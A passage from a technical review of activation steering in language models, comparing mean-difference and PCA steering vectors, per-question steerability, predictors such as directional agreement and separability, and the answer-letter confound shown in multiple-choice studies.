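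A suitable range depends on the size of the activations. The blog post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* notes that activations grow from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed size loses its effect in later layers. It proposes measuring the average activation length at each layer on a few prompts and making the strength proportional to it. This works best if activations at the same layer have similar lengths. Another post, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, reports that in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, the lengths typically vary by 10 to 15% around their average. A strength set this way would therefore be about the same size relative to the activation for most texts. The lengths vary more in Gemma models.

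Steering vectors of equal length can damage the text by different amounts, so a comparison also has to measure fluency and side effects, which Im and Li don't do. *SteeringControl* (2025) is a benchmark for this purpose, with 17 datasets that test three safety-relevant behaviours and how steering them unintentionally affects other behaviours.

Results from other comparisons are mixed. Wong and colleagues report that the simple mean difference consistently beat more complex methods on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering which language a model responds in. Activation addition with a single pair of prompts had failed at this task, at least for French. In the TruthfulQA tests with *EasySteer*, however, PCA was competitive with the mean difference.

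The clearest disagreement comes from *SwordBench* (2026), which tests whether steering an image model can remove the influence of an unwanted feature from its representation of a picture. LAT, RepE's PCA-based procedure, worked best on images with an added watermark. Ordinary PCA worked best on images with added noise or blur, where it also had the fewest side effects. Trained classifiers were better at detecting the unwanted features but didn't steer perfectly. PCA may do well on this task because noise and blur vary strongly across the images, whereas in Llama 2's multiple-choice answers something other than corrigibility varied most.

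"PCA" doesn't always refer to the same baseline. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists PCA as a method that uses no contrasting examples, unlike the mean difference. That description fits PCA of activations. In Im and Li's test on corrigibility, PCA of activations had no measurable effect, while PCA of differences produced a gap of 13 points. A paper that reports beating "PCA" should therefore specify which vectors went into the calculation, whether the software subtracted their mean, and how long the steering vector was.

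## Which behaviours can be steered reliably, and what predicts it

Steering can raise the average score while moving many individual answers the wrong way. Tan and colleagues ran the first large test of CAA's effect on each question. For many behaviours, steering made the intended answer less likely on almost half the questions.

### Forty datasets, one question at a time

Most of Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets come from a collection of two-option questions that a language model wrote to test other models' personality, opinions and attitudes to risk. Each of these datasets has 1,000 questions, of which they used 40% to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a larger model from Alibaba, at layer 21.

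Before a model converts its output into probabilities, it computes a score for every token, called a logit. Tan and colleagues measured the logit difference

*m* = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. They call its slope the steerability of the question. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is

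*S* = (1/7) Σₖ *λ*ₖ *m*(*λ*ₖ)

A slope of 1 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the positive answer by about 2.7. One unit would raise a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%, so the model may not change its answer even when a question is steerable. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect, and Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable.

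The slopes varied widely within every dataset. For corrigibility they clustered around a high value, but for impatience they formed two separate clusters. In many of the least steerable datasets, almost 50% of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed them the wrong way. A vector with no consistent connection to the behaviour would also push about half of the questions the wrong way, so the direction of the effect on these datasets was little better than chance.

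### Why a balanced dataset can still favour one answer

If the answer letter mattered, we would expect two clusters. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by *c* on every question because of the concept, and also raises the logit of B relative to A by *b*. The slope is *c* + *b* where B is the positive answer and *c* − *b* where A is. If *b* is larger than *c*, half of the questions are anti-steerable, even though the average slope is still *c*.

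Tan and colleagues found that some vectors steered more easily towards one answer option than another. The corrigibility vector steered more easily towards B, and a self-awareness vector towards A. On yes-or-no questions, the vectors generally steered more easily towards "Yes". These differences explain a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets, but leave most of it unexplained in others.

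The positive answers were evenly split between the letters, so a constant letter component should have cancelled out in the mean difference. Since the preference remained, it probably arises in the layers after the intervention, which may respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter stands for the behaviour. Correcting for the model's usual preference for one letter wouldn't help, because that would shift the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

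### Changed prompts

Users and developers will often steer a model under prompts that differ from those used to compute the vector. Tan and colleagues therefore added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and compared the steerability of the datasets with and without them. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of results, which is 1 if both rank the datasets in the same order, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen.

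These figures don't measure how much of the effect survived. If every vector lost half its effect, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. On average, the vectors steered less well under changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the gap in behaviour and transfer success. This is a drawback, because steering is most useful for behaviour the model doesn't already show.

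The order of the datasets by steerability was also similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under changed prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This could mean that some behaviours are inherently easier to steer, or that some sets of questions are better written. Both models were tested on the same questions, so an unnoticed flaw in the questions would have affected both. A second set of questions about each behaviour would help decide between these explanations.

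### Seven ways to write the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts make steering more reliable. They used 36 of the datasets and the same Llama model. They built seven types of prompt from one or more of three elements: the answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers that show or avoid it. For each type and dataset, they computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

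All seven prompt types raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the type, steering shifted the logit difference in the wrong direction on 29 to 43% of the test questions. On individual datasets, this share ranged from 3 to 50%. On the six least steerable datasets, some types had a negative average effect. The test questions all used the format of the letter-only prompts, which may have hidden an advantage of the other types.

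Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because two vectors from the same type of prompt had a similarity above 0.99 when computed from 200 or more pairs.

Vectors this different may still share the component that causes the steering effect. Suppose two vectors are *c* + *e*₁ and *c* + *e*₂, where *c* is the shared component, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are equally long and at right angles to *c* and to each other. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.25, each has a similarity of √0.25 = 0.5 to *c*. Even if it is only 0.07, each has a similarity of 0.26 to *c*.

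The extras do seem to cause some harm, though. Braun reports in his thesis that the effects of different prompt types were strongly correlated across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, but much less so across individual questions. The vectors from the five-example prompts were even negatively correlated with many of the others. So the seven methods mostly work on the same behaviours, but often help on different questions.

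### Two measurements that predict success

Both studies by Braun looked for properties of the activations that would identify the steerable datasets in advance. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the activation differences *d*ᵢ and their mean *s*:

agreement = (1/*n*) Σᵢ cos(*d*ᵢ, *s*)

The second is separability. Every activation is projected onto the line through the positive and negative averages, which gives one number per activation. Separability is the distance between the two groups' averages on this line, relative to the variation within the groups:

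*d*′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

Across the 36 datasets, agreement and separability both had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering, the datasets' steerability ranking, and the share of anti-steerable questions. Datasets with higher agreement or separability tended to have stronger steering effects and a smaller share of anti-steerable questions. The two measurements were also correlated with each other.

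Braun's data on vector lengths allow a rough estimate of the agreement. If all differences have the same length *D*, their average cosine similarity with the mean difference *s* is ‖*s*‖/*D*, because the average of *d*ᵢ·*s* is *s*·*s* = ‖*s*‖². In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, which implies an agreement of about 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, a typical difference was more than four times as long, which implies an agreement below 0.25.

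Part of the correlation with the average effect may arise only because shorter vectors push less. Braun added the steering vectors at their original length, and the individual differences had similar lengths in all datasets, so the vectors of the least steerable datasets must have been at most about half as long as those of the most steerable ones. The share of anti-steerable questions is a better test, because lengthening a short vector changes the size of its effect but usually not its sign.

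### Same mean difference, different agreement

Three tiny datasets show what the measurements capture. The activations have two entries, of which the first is the concept:

| Dataset | Negative activations | Positive activations | Agreement | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 1), (3, −1) | 0.89 | 4 |
| Scattered | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 6), (3, −6) | 0.32 | 4 |
| Overlapping | (0, 0), (10, 0) | (2, 1), (12, −1) | 0.89 | 0.4 |

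The mean difference is (2, 0) in all three datasets, so they produce the same steering vector. The measurements therefore describe how well that vector suits the questions in each dataset, which is useful for prediction only if the test questions are similar. Adding (2, 0) to a negative activation brings it within a distance of 1 of its positive partner in the consistent dataset, but leaves it at a distance of 6 in the scattered dataset.

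The scattered dataset has low agreement but good separability, because *d*′ doesn't measure variation perpendicular to the mean difference. In the overlapping dataset, the differences agree well, but the questions vary so much along the concept direction that some negative activations lie far beyond some positive ones.

Greater agreement between the differences doesn't necessarily make steering more reliable. When Braun used instructions without an answer letter, vectors from only ten pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to the full vector in most datasets. If the random variation is independent between pairs, this implies a similarity of about 0.7 between a single difference and the mean, far above the values for the letter-only prompts. Yet these vectors steered no better, probably because the same two instructions precede every question and so add the same component to every difference, whether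 or not that component affects the answer.

### Evidence beyond Llama 2

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports consistent correlations between separability and steering across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

Bas and Novak (2025) found no link between separation and success in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also published as *What Can We Actually Steer?*). They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored the free-text answers from 0 to 100. The correlation was −0.045 and the rank correlation was −0.122, and neither was statistically significant.

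This contradicts Braun less directly than it seems to. Bas and Novak describe their measure of separation both as the size of the activation difference and as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. Unlike *d*′, neither version accounts for the variation within each group. They also measured success by the score after steering rather than the change in score, so a model that was already agreeable would count as well steered towards agreeableness.

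Bas and Novak's scores for types of behaviour have the same limitation. Personality traits averaged 90.8 points, misaligned behaviours such as deception and power seeking 71.3, character types such as pirates 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie 51.4. They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. But when they varied the steering strength, character types and formatting styles had higher peak scores than personality traits and misaligned behaviours. Only the poor result for public figures was the same in both analyses.

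Good separation does not guarantee that steering will work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested a truthfulness vector on 417 TruthfulQA questions, at the layer with the best separation. The gains were between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points, none statistically significant. The same code did change whether the model refused requests, so a software error is an unlikely explanation.

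Agreement between vectors from different datasets can also be a misleading predictor of whether steering works. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 between such vectors in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering with them had no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Perhaps the behaviour has no single direction

Braun suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer reliably because they have no single direction in the model. If the model represents impatience about money and impatience about food differently, the mean of the two represents neither well. In that case, rewriting the prompts should not help much, but adapting the vector to each activation should. The results for the seven prompt types fit the first prediction, but Braun didn't test the second.

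Agreement can also be low simply because the letters affect the differences more than the behaviour does. In a dataset with balanced letters, the differences might be *c* + *q* and *c* − *q*, where *c* is the behaviour vector and *q* is the letter vector. If the two are at right angles, the agreement is ‖*c*‖/√(‖*c*‖² + ‖*q*‖²), which falls to 0.25 when *q* is about 3.9 times as long as *c*. The behaviour would still have a good direction, and the mean difference would point along it, but the vector would be short, so a higher strength might make it work. Testing the least steerable datasets with vectors of equal length would show how often this happens.

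Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations, and they completely separated the positive from the negative ones even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly, because he trained and evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

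*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes two ways a mean difference can fail. The model may not represent the concept at the chosen layer, in which case no steering method can work there. Or it may represent the concept non-linearly, so that the direction separating the examples doesn't line up with the step that produces the output. A score for how well a linear method can read a concept predicted the strength of steering across 24 concept families. Unlike *d*′, this score accounts for how the direction relates to the model's output.

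### The cylindrical account

According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steering can be unpredictable even if every concept has a fixed direction. For each prompt, the hypothesis defines an axis from the prompt's ordinary activation to its activation when an instruction to express the concept is added. The part of a steering vector perpendicular to this axis can promote or suppress the concept, depending on which sector around the axis it points into.

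The axis doesn't determine the sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, add up to zero, so one unit of the first concept gives the same difference as two units of the first plus one unit of each of the others. When the other concepts are present, they may counteract the target concept, but the difference doesn't show whether they are present.

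The hypothesis predicts that two prompts with similar activation differences can respond very differently to the same vector. An experiment with the small model Gemma-2B-IT and 100 concepts measured how similar two prompts' activation differences were, and how far apart the steering strengths were at which the concept first appeared. The correlation between the two was only −0.034. This is compatible with Braun's findings, because he compared whole datasets and this experiment compared single prompts. But the lack of correlation is weak evidence for cylinders, because it would also occur if the required strength depended mainly on something else, such as how unlikely the model was to mention the concept without steering.

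In another experiment, the researchers gradually removed the part of the steering vector at right angles to the axis. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This fits the hypothesis, although removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would need a higher strength to produce the concept or make the text incoherent.

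*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also attributes failures to differences between inputs. In some directions, a small change to the steering vector has large effects that vary erratically from one input to the next. On three of four tasks, restricting a CAA vector to the less sensitive directions revealed when the vector had the wrong sign.

### Do many different vectors act alike?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering can't reveal which direction represents a concept. Adding a steering vector *s* with a small strength *λ* changes the logits by approximately *λJs*, where the matrix *J* describes how the logits respond to the activation. If *Jv* = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*, then *s* and *s* + *v* have the same effect under this approximation. Infinitely many vectors would then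 steer equally well, and only some of them would point towards the concept.

To test this, they steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers then scored the text. The random vectors had an average effect of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. But these vectors had length 1, which may be small compared with the steering vector.

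Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the logits suggest that random vectors do affect the model. A random vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as the steering vector did. They point out that adding the random vector changed the logits 27 to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. A smaller change is expected, because replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles to it moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the second vector. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the ratio of the change from adding to the change from replacing would be 1/√2, or 0.71. For Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73.

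They also compared the mean difference with a PCA vector. The scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors was as low as −0.54. This is probably because neither vector changed the classifier's score much. If both had the same substantial effect at a similarity of −0.54, and if they were equally long and the model responded linearly, the part of the PCA vector at right angles to the mean difference would have to promote the trait about 1.5 times as strongly as the whole mean difference, to offset the part that points the opposite way.

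Steering vectors from Braun's seven prompt types often didn't help on the same questions, even when they were for the same behaviour, which suggests that the differences between the vectors affect steering. Steering towards a concept can still succeed with a vector that also contains other things.

### Neither measurement detects a confound

A confound that is the same in every pair raises both agreement and separability. Take the scattered dataset and add a third entry for text length, which is 0 in every negative activation and 6 in every positive one. The mean difference becomes (2, 0, 6):

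| Scattered dataset | Agreement | *d*′ | Similarity of the vector to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confound | 0.32 | 4 | 1.00 |
| With the confound | 0.73 | 40 | 0.32 |

Both measurements now predict much better steering, but the vector points mostly towards longer texts. A test in which the positive answers are also longer would seem to confirm the prediction.

Common control experiments also can't separate the intended concept from a confound that differs between the positive and negative examples. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares CAA vectors with random vectors of equal length and with vectors computed after shuffling the positive and negative labels. If the original vector works better than these, its effect depends on the contrast between the two sets of examples. But the effect could still come from either the concept or the confound, because shuffling the labels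 removes both.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reassigned the answer labels and found that part of the steering effect stayed with the old label.

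## Social norms or answer letters: what a vector from multiple-choice questions controls

One can test whether a steering vector controls a concept or an answer letter by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stand for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about social norms in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. In their main test, the vector mostly kept favouring the same letter.

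### Cooking on a boat

The questions come from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompt contains a description of the scenario, a request to classify the behaviour, and the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected" with short explanations, and it ends with "Answer:".

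Gao and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, before the model wrote its answer letter, and subtracted the engineer's activation from the chef's. The average difference over up to 2,048 such pairs is a vector for moving from taboo to expected. They built two more vectors, from taboo to normal and from normal to expected, in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Unlike CAA pairs, these texts don't contain an answer. But a model that classifies both scenarios correctly is about to write C for the chef and A for the engineer, so the difference can still include a preference for C over A. Averaging can't cancel this preference, because C meant "expected" in every example.

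For the test, suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector controls the meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it controls the letter, it should raise C relative to A, although C now means "normal". Gao and colleagues measured both changes in log odds, where a change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. These are the averages over the three contrasts and four models:

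| A / B / C now mean | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the vector's effect on the answer letters equals its effect on the answers' meanings, so the usual test can't distinguish the two. After every reassignment of the letters, the vector had a larger effect on the old letters than on the meanings, and in two cases its effect on the meanings was in the wrong direction.

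The last column measures more than the meaning part of the vector, because a push on the old letters also changes the score for the new meanings. A simple model can separate the letter effect from the meaning effect. Suppose the vector raises the old target letter over the old source letter by *L* and the target meaning over the source meaning by *M*, with the third letter and third meaning each halfway between the other two. Averaged over the three contrasts, swapping two letters gives effects of *L* and *M*, while moving all three letters gives *L* − *M*/2 and *M* − *L*/2. Solving these equations for each row and averaging the results gives *L* ≈ 3.6 and *M* ≈ 1.0. With the original letters, the two effects should add up to 4.6, close to the measured 4.63. By this estimate, the letter accounts for almost four fifths of the original gain.

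### Separating the letter from its place in the list

In this test, A was always on the first line and C on the third, so the vector might have steered the model towards the last line rather than the letter C. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six ways of assigning meanings to symbols with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six orders of the lines, which gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 versions of each question.

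Suppose X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the lines appear in the order Z, X, Y. If the vector from taboo to expected follows meaning, it raises X relative to Y. If it follows the symbol's place in its series, it raises Z, the counterpart of C, relative to X, the counterpart of A. If it follows position on the page, it raises Y, now on the third line, relative to Z, on the first.

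| Model | Meaning | Symbol | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol had a larger effect than the line in all four models, and a larger effect than the meaning in all but Qwen. These figures average over all three symbol sets, but the symbol's effect was much weaker with symbols that didn't appear in the examples. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers, and in Qwen from 2.66 to 1.55 and 0.43. So the vector mainly favours the letter itself, and only some of this effect carries over to the corresponding symbol in another series.

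Qwen was the exception in the full crossing, probably in part because of the unfamiliar symbols and changed line orders. In a separate test that kept the letters A to C and the order of the lines, Qwen too moved more with the old letters than with the meanings.

Without steering, the models classified only 47 to 51% of the scenarios correctly, where guessing would give 33%. This low accuracy does not seem to be the main reason the vector contained little meaning. On the 309 pairs that a model answered correctly under all six letter assignments, the symbol's lead over the meaning was 0.43, not much less than the 0.58 for all pairs.

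### Why the last token contains the letter

The information a model needs to predict the next token has to reach the last token of the prompt. When the prompt ends in "Answer:", this includes the scenario, the question, the options and the instruction to reply with a letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced how this works in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They gave a model the same question twice, with the correct answer once at A and once at B, and copied the last-token activation from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying at layer 24 changed the answer from A to B. Later layers mostly made the chosen letter more probable.

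Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked questions with options labelled with symbols such as Q, Z, R and X. Some models first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the symbols in the prompt only in a late layer. If Gao's models work similarly, a push towards C before the switch could become a push towards Z after it, which would explain why some of the effect carries over.

Gao and colleagues extracted their vectors about 75% of the way through each model, roughly where Olmo's choice of letter becomes fixed. They also compared other depths, using vectors of equal length and measuring effects as differences in probability instead of log odds. Halfway through the models, the effect on the meanings was 0.06 larger than the effect on the old letters. The effect on the letters was larger by 0.10 at 62.5% of the depth and by 0.24 at 75%. CAA on the smaller Llama 2 model used layer 13 of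 32, which is early enough to avoid most of this effect, but Panickssery and colleagues read the activation at the letter itself, so the letter is present from the start.

Reading the activation at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, reduced the effect on the old letters from 0.218 to 0.004. It also reduced the effect on the meanings, from 0.017 to 0.007, so it doesn't solve the problem. Rescaling the vector to its former length restored neither effect. The model probably doesn't compute how acceptable the cooking is until it processes the question. Zou and colleagues use a question-like template when they extract concepts, so that the model computes the concept they want to read.

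### A small part of the vector moves the letters

To find which part of the vector was responsible, Gao and colleagues calculated which changes to the last-token activation most affect the model's preference between two letters. They summarised these changes in 4 to 16 directions per model, then split the steering vector into a part within these directions and a remainder at right angles to them. The part within them made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it produced 96.3% of the vector's effect on the old letters. The remainder alone produced 1.0%.

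These percentages are not very surprising, because the directions were chosen for their effect on letter preferences, and a vector at right angles to them should hardly affect letters. The concentration of 15.4% of the squared length in so few directions is more informative. A random vector would have well under 1% there, since the activations have several thousand entries.

The remainder didn't make the models follow the meaning either, even when scaled to the full vector's length. But the test measured meaning through the probabilities of letters, which the remainder can barely change, so it might still affect free text.

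Stronger evidence comes from a vector that Gao and colleagues built only from the calculated effects on letter preferences, without subtracting one kind of scenario from another. At equal length, this vector moved the old letters by 0.417, compared with 0.215 for the mean difference. Most of the mean difference's effect on this test therefore requires no information about social norms.

### Averaging over all letter assignments

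If the confound comes from the fixed letters, varying them in the examples should help. Gao and colleagues computed a vector under each of the six assignments, averaged the six and rescaled the result to the original vector's length. They then repeated the crossing with all 108 versions. The table shows the effect on the symbols minus the effect on the meanings, so a negative number means the vector mainly affected the meanings.

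| Model | Original vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Balancing made all four models follow the meaning more, and only Mistral still followed the symbol slightly more than the meaning. With the original letters, the averaged vector raised the log odds by 1.26, and the original vector raised them by 4.62. This fits the estimate of 1.0 for the meaning part, which the rescaling would have increased to about 1.3. When the answers were the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the averaged vector did better, with 3.91 against 2.85. A benchmark that kept the original letters would therefore have ranked the averaged vector far below the original, even though the averaged vector was better.

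The test partly favours the averaged vector, because it uses the same six assignments that went into the average. The result with written-out answers doesn't have this problem.

A vector can also follow the meaning of the answers without improving the models' judgement. The vector from taboo to expected pushes the engineer's cooking towards "expected" just as it does the chef's. Neither the original nor the averaged vector improved the models' ranking of the two scenarios in each pair. Compared with random vectors, the share of correct rankings fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points across four answer formats.

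The published CAA vectors for Llama 2, which were built from examples where the letter marking the behaviour varied, passed a simpler version of the test. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two answers' letters, the vectors for hallucination and refusal had 0.94 to 1.10 times their original effect. A vector that mainly made one letter more likely would have had the opposite effect on every question after the swap. So the NormBank result shows what can happen when the letters are fixed, but it doesn't show that every vector from multiple-choice questions has this fault.

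### Other tasks and other labels

Gao and colleagues repeated the letter test on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. On average, the vectors again followed the old letters more than the meaning under all five reassignments, but Qwen followed the meaning in every one. Qwen also had the highest accuracy of the four models without steering, at 61 to 83%. Accuracy alone can't explain the difference, though, because Gemma followed the letters most strongly and its accuracy was 64 to 67%.

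On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions rated bad, ok or good, the steering effect averaged over the models followed the answers' meaning under all five reassignments of the letters. Its pairs contain different actions rather than the same action in two contexts, so the vector may contain more information about the usual topics of bad and good actions. The layers also differed. In three of the four models, the vector came from a layer about halfway through the model, where the letters had little influence on NormBank either. The result therefore doesn't show whether the task or the layer caused the difference.

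The same problem occurs when the answer labels are words. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studies Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "entailment" to every question in a test of simple logic. The model correctly accepted that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also accepted that Alice is married to herself if she is married to Bob. Yuan and Vlachos computed a mean difference between the model's successes and failures. Since every success was an entailment and every failure a contradiction, this was also a difference between the two labels.

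When the vector was applied only to contradictions, the model got all of them right. Applying it to entailments reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model called most of them contradictions. A vector from PCA reduced accuracy to 44.2%, so both baselines had the same fault. Steering only at the final label had the full effect, while steering only during the written reasoning had none.

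Yuan and Vlachos state that no steering strength repaired the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But their table for the combined test lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. The test at 1.5 shows that steering pushed answers towards one label, but the case against weaker steering is unclear.

A vector can also track how much the model already favours an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, steered the model Gemma 3 4B with the average difference between correct and wrong answers to questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. They argue that because models usually prefer correct answers, the vector represents the model's preference rather than correctness.

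This can't explain the NormBank result, since a model's preference should follow an answer's meaning when its letter changes. It could explain why some vectors have the opposite of their intended effect on questions that the model gets wrong.

### When free text disagrees with multiple choice

Gao and colleagues also tested the published CAA vectors on free-text answers. Three language models scored 918 answers for the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. On a sample of 180, their scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters who didn't know how the model had been steered. The table gives the change in log odds on multiple-choice questions, followed by the change in the median free-text score. The free-text test used a higher steering strength, so only the signs and statistical significance of the changes are comparable.

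| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B: multiple choice | 7B: free text | Llama 2 13B: multiple choice | 13B: free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 | 0.29 | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 2.80 | −0.36 | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | 1.74 | −0.66 | 0.49 |

Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, steering raised hallucination by 1.60 points and sycophancy by 1.11, but did not raise refusal. The increase in hallucination came mainly from the 13B model, and the increase in sycophancy from the 7B model. The other free-text changes in each model weren't statistically significant.

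The disagreement over sycophancy also appeared in the original CAA tests. The answer letters don't explain the refusal result, because the vector passed the test in which they were swapped. The test questions may have left little room for change. The average change in refusal scores from one of the three scoring models was 0.00, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00, so practically none of its scores moved.

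Testing on more multiple-choice questions won't reveal such disagreements. *How Far Can You Steer?* used one set of multiple-choice questions to choose steering settings for seven behaviours in four models, and another set to measure the effects. The effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, but the vectors transferred unevenly to free text.

### Where to read the activation in free text

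A researcher who wants to avoid answer letters can build the vector from ordinary text, but then has to decide where to read the activation. As *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out, a written answer has no single token that obviously represents it. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared six options in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered towards 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs, sounding angry, refusing and talking nonsense, and counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable. These are the average success rates over the models and several ways of computing the vector:

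| Text from which the vector comes | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Reading activations at the last token before the answer worked best, and reading them from the answer alone worked worst, even though only the answer shows the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends on what the model is about to do rather than on what the text already contains. They chose the layer and strength for each reading position by its test score, which inflates the rates. When they chose these settings on separate questions, the best position still beat the worst by 20 to 29 percentage points.

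Tasks such as finding the opposite of a word support this explanation. After the prompt "big", the model has to compute "small", but only until it has written the word. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over a text that included the answer. In an angry reply, however, the model has to maintain an angry tone at every token, which may be why averaging over complete exchanges also worked fairly well.

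Gao's results come from the same position, the last token before the answer. If the activation there contains what the model is about to write, it contains a letter for a multiple-choice question and the start of an angry or evasive reply for an open question. In that case, the form of the question matters more than the position.

For the two baselines, the choice of position may also matter less than the averages suggest. Ye and colleagues report separate results for each way of computing the vector only for Gemma 2 9B. On that model, the mean difference reached 0.767 at the last token before the answer and 0.786 when averaged over instruction, question and answer. PCA of the differences reached 0.827 and 0.826 in the same two settings. The large gaps between positions came from other methods, particularly PCA without negative examples. With the answer alone, however, the averaged version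 of the mean difference reached only 0.324.

The activation at the last token before the answer also reflects the chat format and the wording of the question. One of the prompts for "dog" contains an instruction to write about dogs, three example answers, a new question, and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Ye and colleagues compared the activations for such prompts with those for the new question and unfinished reply alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.55 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.82 in Qwen, so much of the activation was unrelated to the target.

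They therefore used the shortened prompt as the negative example, so that both texts end in the same words. Their ordinary negative examples had different endings. The matched endings improved both baselines in all three models:

| Model | Mean difference: ordinary negatives | Matched endings | PCA: ordinary negatives | Matched endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.601 | 0.863 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
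| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.546 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.584 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.770 |

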